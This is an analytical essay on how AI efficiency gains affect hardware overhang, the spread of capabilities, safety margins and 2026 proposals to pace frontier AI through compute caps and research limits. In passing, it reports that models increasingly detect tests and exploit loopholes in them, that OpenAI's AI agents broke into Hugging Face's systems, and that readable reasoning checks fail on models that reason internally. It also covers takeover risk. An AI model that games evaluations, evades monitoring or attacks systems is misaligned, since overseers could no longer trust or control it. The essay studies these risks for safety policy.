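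The model also leaves out the safety research lost when takeoff starts sooner. Commenters on the post raised two other problems. First, the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, so the room for investment isn't fixed, and spending more early leaves less time for unused capacity to build up. Second, technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. A pause could give governments and labs time to set up that control, and the maximum speed would then matter much less.

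### Would a gradual takeoff be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument for haste in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that scarce hardware would not reliably prevent a jump, because even an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand smarter-than-human systems run much faster than people. They think there is plenty of room for such discoveries, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

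This is a serious problem for Altman's version. Building AI early may reduce the hardware overhang but still leave a huge software overhang, which the first capable AI could use up quickly. But, as with Eth and Davidson's estimate for the brain, room for improvement doesn't show that anyone could find the improvements quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call the argument practically a non sequitur. They say nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its developers intend, and they see no reason why building more AI systems as soon as possible would solve that. This goes too far, because Altman and Christiano do give a reason. They argue that researchers learn more from stronger models and have more time to do so if progress is gradual. Researchers might still not learn enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are much too far from a solution for gradual progress to be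 enough.

### What about cheaper architectures?

The argument about scarce chips doesn't carry over directly to architecture. A lab that uses more of the world's chips now has fewer left for a sudden expansion later. But if it finds a design that needs a tenth of the compute, its existing chips can do ten times as much, and so can everyone else's once the design spreads.

But a better design may also bring powerful AI sooner, when there are fewer chips. Suppose that the number of chips a lab has grows 4× a year and that ordinary software progress cuts the compute needed to train and run models by a factor of 3 each year. The table shows how an additional 10× gain changes the number of copies the lab can run when powerful AI arrives.

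| What becomes 10× cheaper | Arrival of powerful AI | Copies the lab can run on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 11 months earlier | A tenth as many |
| Training and running | 11 months earlier | The same number |
| Running only | No direct change | 10 times as many |

In the middle row, the new design cuts the compute needed to run each copy by a factor of 10. But the lab has 11 fewer months to buy chips, so it ends up with 3.6 times fewer. It also misses 11 months of ordinary software progress, which would have cut the compute per copy by a factor of 2.8. Multiplied together, these losses come to a factor of 10 and cancel the gain. A design that cuts the compute needed for both training and running therefore brings powerful AI forward without reducing the hardware overhang. Designs that mainly cut the compute needed for running, as sparse attention does on long texts, make the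 overhang larger.

Some other software improvements do make the later jump smaller. In the backfire model's example, developers combine many calls to a weaker model to run ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029, instead of waiting until 2030 and starting with 10,000 cheap ones. The expensive system arrives sooner but can do much less at first, so capabilities rise more gradually. An architecture that made those calls cheap would remove this advantage.

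A new architecture can also use up some of the software overhang, but only if developers would otherwise have found it later, as part of a sudden burst. Suppose automated researchers would make software 1,000 times more efficient during takeoff, and people find 10× of that beforehand. Takeoff then starts 11 months earlier, before people have made the 2.8× of ordinary software progress expected in those months, so the remaining burst is about 280-fold instead of 100-fold. If another lab would have found the same design next year anyway, and takeoff is further off than that, the burst doesn't shrink. It could grow if the design makes further improvements possible.

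Most architecture research probably does little to slow later progress, because many well-funded labs already compete to find better designs. Christiano expects software progress in general to slow later progress somewhat, but he thinks the argument matters less for more efficient language models than for agents. If a 2× gain brought powerful AI 3.3 months closer, but slower progress later offset a fifth of that, powerful AI would still arrive 2.6 months sooner. The trade would be worthwhile only if each month gained later were worth more than five times as much as a month lost now.

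## How do efficiency gains cut the time available for safety?

The safety margin for a dangerous AI capability is the time people have to prepare before many actors can use it. It is the sum of the time to arrival, which runs from now until a developer first builds a system with the capability, and the time to spread, which runs from then until many others have such a system. Before arrival, researchers can design tests and governments can write rules, but nobody can study the system itself. During the spread, the developer can study the system and others can prepare defences while few people can misuse it.

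An efficiency gain can shorten both. If a lab's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a 2× gain cuts the time to arrival by about 3.3 months. The time to spread depends on how quickly poorer developers catch up. Suppose that when the leading lab reaches the capability, a small developer can afford only a hundredth as much training compute. If it spends the same amount every year while chips improve 1.5× and software 3×, its effective compute grows 4.5× a year, and it catches up after

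ln 100 / ln 4.5 ≈ 3.1 years.

Small developers can often catch up faster than this, because they can copy published methods and distil stronger models. If catch-up software progress is 16× a year, the median in Scher's data, the wait drops to about 17 months.

The table shows what a 2× gain does in the slower case if every developer gets it.

| When the gain arrives | Time to arrival | Time to spread |
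|---|---|---|
| Well before the capability exists | 3.3 months shorter | 2.2 months shorter |
| Just after the capability first exists | No change | 5.5 months shorter |

Either way, the small developer has the capability 5.5 months sooner. It gains more months than the leader because its effective compute grows more slowly, so the same doubling would otherwise have taken it longer. A rival whose effective compute grows as fast as the leader's would gain the same 3.3 months, so the gap between them would not change.

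### Why leaders can stay ahead

Cheaper training often doesn't close the gap between rich and poor developers, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They separate two effects, which Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had described for methods that need less training data. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. A lab with a large budget benefits from this too, so it has usually moved ahead by the time smaller developers reach its old level.

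In this model, a dangerous capability appears first at the few developers that spend the most on compute, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals. While one capability spreads, the leading developers are approaching the next. They may be able to use their better models for defence, for instance to find security holes before others can exploit them with weaker models.

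Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to grow if they raise their spending faster than everyone else. The advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful, as happened with handwritten digit recognition in the early 2000s, when accuracy passed 99%. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, the leaders' better models may offer little protection against it. Some fields may also favour attackers however large the lead. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one.

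Dangerous capabilities can also spread almost immediately. Thieves may steal a model's parameters, or its developer may release them before anyone notices what the model can do. Some dangerous capabilities may need little compute from the start. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

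### The adaptation buffer

The access effect makes it hard to keep a capability out of dangerous hands for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

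Rules for the most advanced systems avoid this problem, since training those systems still takes huge clusters of chips. Rules meant to block a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to cover more people and cheaper machines every year. Toner thinks a serious attempt to block such a capability indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

She would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help the operators of water and power systems improve their security. Much of this work doesn't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as a crucial complement to controls on what AI systems can do.

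The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any system has it. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer, as do delays before the capability becomes widely available. Toner values the current practice of developers keeping their most advanced models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. If testers forecast a capability six months before it exists, and freely available copies follow five months after it arrives, the buffer is 11 months. If every developer unexpectedly gets a 2× efficiency gain just after the forecast, and all of them grow 12-fold a year, the buffer drops to less than eight months.

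An efficiency gain can also apply to models that people have already downloaded. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make these models much better at hacking. This is plausible, because Davidson and colleagues found several post-training methods that give large gains using a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Delaying the release of new models would not protect anyone from such techniques.

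Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse. A system that escapes human control could do its damage from the lab that first builds it, so the delay before the technology spreads may offer no protection against that danger.

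### How long does a capability take to spread?

The best current evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a developer releases one, other people can use its capabilities without paying to train it. Epoch AI measured how far these models lagged behind closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag averaged four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright.

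Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months, and an earlier analysis found an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025, so there is little sign that open-weight models are closing the gap in general capability. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some outside companies may run the open-weight models they host badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

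The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, and they include no active defenders.

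Other estimates for hacking are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found open-weight models 5.7 months behind the best models on 291 tasks. The length of task the best models could complete also doubled every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index for hacking and tested a newer model, GLM-5.3.

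A lag of a few months can still leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

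The lag also varies between models and may change quickly. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months because their developers are losing access to chips and to the outputs of stronger models.

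Even after a model's release, some people can't afford the hardware to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A copy of their analysis on the Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for a gaming chip that cost under $2,500. Developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

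Attackers who rent hardware face low costs too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again. Epoch AI also lists an October 2026 experiment with security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

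Efficiency gains help to explain why the lag is so short. In the data behind Epoch AI's estimate, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index, close to GPT-5's 150. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about one-eleventh of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If shared software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, it would take more than two years to produce a reduction that large. Distillation, other catch-up methods or errors in the compute figures must account for the rest. With less efficient methods, developers of open-weight models would need many more chips to stay this close.

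### Who holds the gain?

A new architecture's effect on the safety margin depends on who can use it. Suppose a leading lab is 24 months from a dangerous capability and its closest rival is 30 months away. Both labs' effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The table shows what happens if one or both get a 2× efficiency gain today.

| Who has the 2× gain | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Leader's lead |
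|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader only | Month 20.7 | Month 30 | 9.3 months |
| Both | Month 20.7 | Month 26.7 | 6 months |
| Rival only | Month 24 | Month 26.7 | 2.7 months |

If the leader keeps the gain secret, its lead grows by 3.3 months. It could build the system in month 20.7, test it for 3.3 months and release it in month 24, the same month as without the gain. The rival still finishes in month 30, so the safety margin is no shorter, and more of it comes after the system is built, when researchers can study it. If the leader publishes the design, both labs finish 3.3 months sooner, so the lead is unchanged but the safety margin is 3.3 months shorter.

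The case for secrecy depends on the leader using the extra months for testing and on the secret lasting, and both are hard to guarantee. The performance effect gives the leader the option of training a still more capable model instead. If the rival finds the same design within the next 26 months, it can still arrive in month 26.7, and the extra lead disappears. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Methods still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

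A leader's secret methods may also do less to speed its own progress than to slow others in catching up. Mertens and colleagues found that methods matter much more for cheap models than at the frontier, and concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to chips. The methods behind reasoning models may spread differently, but their study left those out.

Secrecy also harms safety, because researchers outside the leading lab can't check a design they haven't seen or use it to make their own experiments cheaper.

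A new design can also make earlier safety work less useful. For example, many current models write out steps before they answer, and developers can check those steps for warning signs. This check would not work on a model that reasons in internal states instead of readable text.

A month of testing may achieve less than it used to, even without a change of design. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The same lead of a few months would then provide less assurance with each generation of models.

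### Does safety work speed up too?

An architecture that halves the compute needed to train a model also lets safety researchers run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Open-weight models help too, because some safety research requires access to the parameters, as AISI points out.

These benefits make up for the lost time only if safety work speeds up enough. If a gain brings a capability forward from T months away to T − t, safety researchers have to work T/(T − t) times as fast to finish the same amount before it arrives. Suppose that doubling the number of experiments makes safety research 2^a times as fast. If a is 1, research speeds up in proportion to the number of experiments, and if a is 0, extra experiments don't help. The table shows the minimum value of a at which a 2× gain leaves safety no worse off, assuming effective compute grows 12-fold per year.

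| Time to arrival without the gain | Time to arrival with the gain | Speed needed | Smallest sufficient a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 20.7 months | 1.16× | 0.22 |
| 12 months | 8.7 months | 1.39× | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 2.7 months | 2.3× | 1.18 |

Cheaper experiments could plausibly make up for the lost months if the capability is two years away, but almost certainly not if it is six months away, because safety research would then have to speed up by more than the number of experiments increases. Even the two-year case is optimistic, because experiments on the newest models get no cheaper if labs use the efficiency gain to train better models.

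The value of a must also differ a lot between kinds of safety work. It may be high for research that mainly consists of training and testing small models, but it is close to zero for passing a law, building a vaccine factory or replacing a hospital's software. Much of the work to be done during Toner's adaptation buffer is of this slower kind, so cheaper AI does little to make up for a shorter buffer.

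AI can speed up some defensive work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The disagreement is partly about who does the defending. A technology company with skilled staff may gain as much from a cheap model as its attackers do, while a hospital may not be able to install fixes any faster.

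The most optimistic reply is that AI systems will do alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what its developers intend. A cheaper architecture would let a lab run more automated alignment researchers, but it would also let the lab run more capabilities researchers, which may be easier to use because their results are easier to check. An agent trying to speed up a training run can soon measure whether it has succeeded, while one trying to make a model safer may show only that the model now passes a test. That is weak evidence if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Capabilities could therefore advance faster than safety even if a lab divided its automated researchers evenly between the two.

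To test whether safety work keeps pace, researchers could track the resources it needs to reach a fixed result, as they do when measuring software progress. For example, one team could plant hidden flaws in a model, and another could record how much compute and how many weeks it needs to find 90% of them. Repeating this each year would show whether safety testing is getting faster, provided each test uses a model as capable as the current best, because the methods have to work on new systems. A lab could also give the same AI assistants to its safety and capabilities teams, then compare how much time each team saves on tasks whose results independent experts can check.

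For misuse, the relevant measure is calendar time. Researchers could compare how long hospitals, power companies and ordinary users take to install a security fix with how long an open-weight model takes to turn that fix into an attack. In the Firefox experiment, the attacks worked before users had the fixes. Researchers could also compare how long organisations need to prepare for a new capability with how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models. If cheaper AI cut defenders' delays by at least as many weeks as it cut their warning time, defenders would be keeping up.

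## Would a slowdown hold if efficiency kept improving?

A limit on training compute alone would probably become ineffective within a few years, because better software lets developers train an equally capable model with less compute. A slowdown could last longer if governments also restricted AI research or limited what models can do, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge ideas or capabilities. The question became practical in 2026, when leading AI companies began to call for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development without ending it.

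### What the companies proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

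Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but he argued that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that governments seek an agreement with China.

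The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, described mixed reactions among policymakers. The White House later took steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents and, in an accord with the industry, backed outside evaluators, but neither measure limits how fast companies develop AI.

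At the end of November, Amodei (2026) was still asking for a law, and set out five principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while repeating that a halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

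Anthropic also slowed down slightly on its own. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continued, and according to UA.News, Amodei expects it to offset part of the delay. If software improves 3× a year, six weeks of research lets the January run match one with 14% more compute. Effective compute growing 12-fold a year increases by about 33% in six weeks, so on these assumptions better software would offset a little under half of the delay.

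Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, which is shorter than the one it wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need only six more generations of models to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total about 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overestimate the delay, because a company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

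Others object that the plan gives regulators too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulators honest. He also expects incumbents to write the rules for frontier labs and use them to shut out competitors. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. By the end of November, the companies' public support for pacing had led to some voluntary measures but no shared limit.

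### How quickly would a compute cap wear out?

The most detailed proposal for a compute cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would have covered some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

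Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Software then has to become 100 times more efficient before anyone can train the model under the cap. If the compute needed falls r-fold each year, this takes

ln 100 / ln r years.

The table gives the result for three rates of software progress and for two smaller amounts of compute.

| Compute available | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
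|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, one year on 16 chips | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²² FLOP, no approval needed | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The middle row matters because Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and reach 2.5 × 10²³ in a year. Their owner could therefore break the approval rule long before better software brought the dangerous model within the compute limit for approved runs.

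A higher starting requirement gives more time. If the dangerous model initially needs 10²⁷ FLOP, every figure in the table rises by 2.1 years when efficiency improves 3× a year, by one year at 10× and by about seven months at 60×.

Governments could also keep lowering the limits, but enforcement would become more intrusive. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to one chip after two and a half years to keep the same level of protection, or after 14 months at 10× a year. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be morally undesirable.

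*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the same range of 3× to 60× a year. The top of that range is probably too high for progress under a worldwide cap, because it comes from Scher's estimate of catch-up progress. If the cap held, nobody could train a stronger model for others to catch up with. Developers could still learn from models trained before the cap, but that would mostly help them match those models.

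Two other developments could make a cap stop working sooner than the table implies. First, a cap on training doesn't limit how much compute a finished model can use to answer a question. If the 26-fold gain that Davidson and colleagues reported from choosing among many candidate answers also applied to the dangerous capability, the factor of 100 would shrink to less than 4. But this method takes a lot of inference compute, so it might require large clusters that inspectors already watch. Second, AI systems trained within the limit could become good enough at research to speed up software progress.

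### Would a cap slow research too?

The calculation assumes that software would improve as fast under a cap as it does now. A cap could slow that progress by leaving researchers too little compute for experiments, and by keeping training runs too small to get the full benefit of improvements that depend on scale. If an architecture's advantage grew with scale as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, a 30× gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 8× at 10²⁴. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 13 months when training runs stay the same size. At that rate, the 4.2 years in the table would become 7.2.

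The best direct evidence on how much compute researchers need comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, including some carried over from earlier models. They range from new architectures to better ways to spread training across many chips. For each one, he took the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model trained in its experiments. Where he could, he also worked out the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

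Many important ideas needed very little computation. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training between chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

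Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s gives about the same result. The MIRI proposal allows 16 H100s without monitoring, so researchers could have developed at least half of these innovations on unmonitored hardware.

Losing half of all innovations would still slow software progress from 3× a year to about 1.7× if every innovation contributed equally, and the gap in the example would take 8.4 years to close. But some innovations contribute far more than others. The transformer counts as just one of the 36, and it would have stayed well within either limit.

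The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, run their chips for longer and look for ideas that need less compute to test. Or it may understate the effect, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, and failed attempts and later full-scale tests can take much more compute. He also had no data on post-training or on innovations that companies kept secret.

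The compute needed to develop an innovation has also been rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, it grew about 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), much faster than the price of computation fell. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need experiments totalling 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A limit of 16 chips would then stop far more than half of new innovations. A ban on single runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop fewer, because a lab could divide the same total among many smaller runs. The trend may reflect the compute researchers had more than the compute they needed, since people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments.

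Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically. This conclusion fits his data on early experiments well, but it is less certain for gains that appear only at large scale, because nobody could confirm or use those gains under a strict cap.

### Restricting research as well as compute

For this reason, the MIRI proposal also bans research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for them. The steady fall in compute requirements would make any fixed limit obsolete. A single discovery, such as the transformer, can also bring years of progress with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Finally, researchers might find a way to build AI without large amounts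 of compute.

Enforcement would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which makes enforcement more manageable. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

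These checks have weaknesses. Barnett points out in his 2026 paper that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let rivals inspect secret state programmes. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. Research is harder to trace than chips, whose manufacture and sale leave records, because two researchers can develop an idea in private and test it on a few chips. A research ban might therefore slow the open exchange of methods without stopping a determined government.

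A ban on research would also have drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable, and they want a halt that could last for decades. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or who expects safety research to succeed quickly, has much less reason to accept the ban.

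Barnett replies to those who would rather wait that some losses are permanent. Nobody can take back a published method. A model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few, and its parameters fit in about a terabyte of storage, so a government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. He adds that there will be no clear warning when restraint becomes impossible. His recommendations are therefore fairly modest and mostly preserve the option to act later. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories and developing ways to monitor what chips do. The uncertainty about timing weakens his case somewhat, because he can't say how much would be lost by a delay of one or two years.

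### Limits that target capability or automated research

Some proposals avoid compute caps. Amodei would rather let a qualified agency block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. Pachocki suggested a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Labs would agree on a score that no model may beat until they can monitor such models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he didn't name a first threshold and that the labs hadn't reached a binding deal.

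A better architecture can make a compute cap obsolete, but not a capability limit. Developers may reach the limit sooner and with less compute, but the limit itself doesn't change. Toner's argument implies, though, that regulators would have to test more developers each year. A limit based on perplexity could also miss some gains, since Pachocki concedes that reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

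The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes four ways for the United States to slow its own companies. The first is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. This would stop frontier training, but people could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. A longer-lasting option requires companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would measure capabilities and adjust these shares, and would need to do so more often if software improved quickly.

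The third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would have a large effect if progress is accelerating but little effect if AI contributes little to research, so sceptics of a software intelligence explosion might accept it. But human researchers could continue at full speed, and auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research.

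The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project imagines that this could cut the risk of a permanent AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. But nobody has shown that assessors can estimate such risks to within a percentage point. A limit on risk would also reward safer designs, even if they are less efficient. Companies could agree to use an architecture that needs ten times as much compute but is easier to monitor. At recent growth rates, that would set them back about 11 months.

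| What the rule limits | Example | What better software does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in a training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Allows more capable models under the same limit each year |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | 5% | Makes each experiment achieve more |
| Use of new models in AI research | Wait of 60 days to 9 months | Leaves the wait unchanged, but human research continues |
| Capability or risk | Threshold set by an agency | Leaves the threshold unchanged, but more developers can reach it |

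The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional version of pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and at what level. It would then encourage only companies that passed such a threshold to move staff and compute to spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Progress under this plan could still be much faster than it is today.

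IFP differs from the AI Futures Project mainly on when to act. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI can replace all of a company's software engineers. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and some of them would start pacing now. IFP wants evidence first, because slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. It notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster progress with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. For now, IFP recommends better information, more money for government testing and work on verification, which would all be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

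IFP's approach works well if people can choose the right threshold and notice when a company reaches it. Barnett rejects that assumption. If capabilities jumped between two rounds of tests, as they might after an efficiency gain, a conditional rule would take effect too late. But acting early has its own risks. The AI Futures Project says early pacing would add time mostly at lower levels of capability, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. A long international slowdown could also leave a hardware overhang.

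### Would China overtake the United States?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on and take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because it thinks China trails by four to eight months but would advance more slowly without new American models and methods to learn from.

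In December, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that Chinese models trail the public American frontier by six to seven months. The true gap may be about two months wider, because American labs often hold back their best models while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Without American progress to follow, Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind.

The second figure rests largely on a calculation by IFP. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, and past scaling trends suggest this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The formula used earlier for efficiency gains gives a similar 13.4 months (12 × ln 16 / ln 12). IFP then estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of this lead. The evidence for that estimate is thin, consisting of a few cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

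ChinaTalk calls the wider process "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. Chinese labs can copy methods that American labs have already tested, and they can buy training data and practice tasks for less a few months after these go on sale. They may also benefit from theft. These advantages would shrink if American labs slowed down.

This means a slowdown would reduce the American lead less than it first appears, but how much less depends on the form of the slowdown. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If American labs instead kept training at full speed and delayed each release, Chinese labs would have less to copy and the real gap might grow. Delaying releases would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow capability growth inside the labs.

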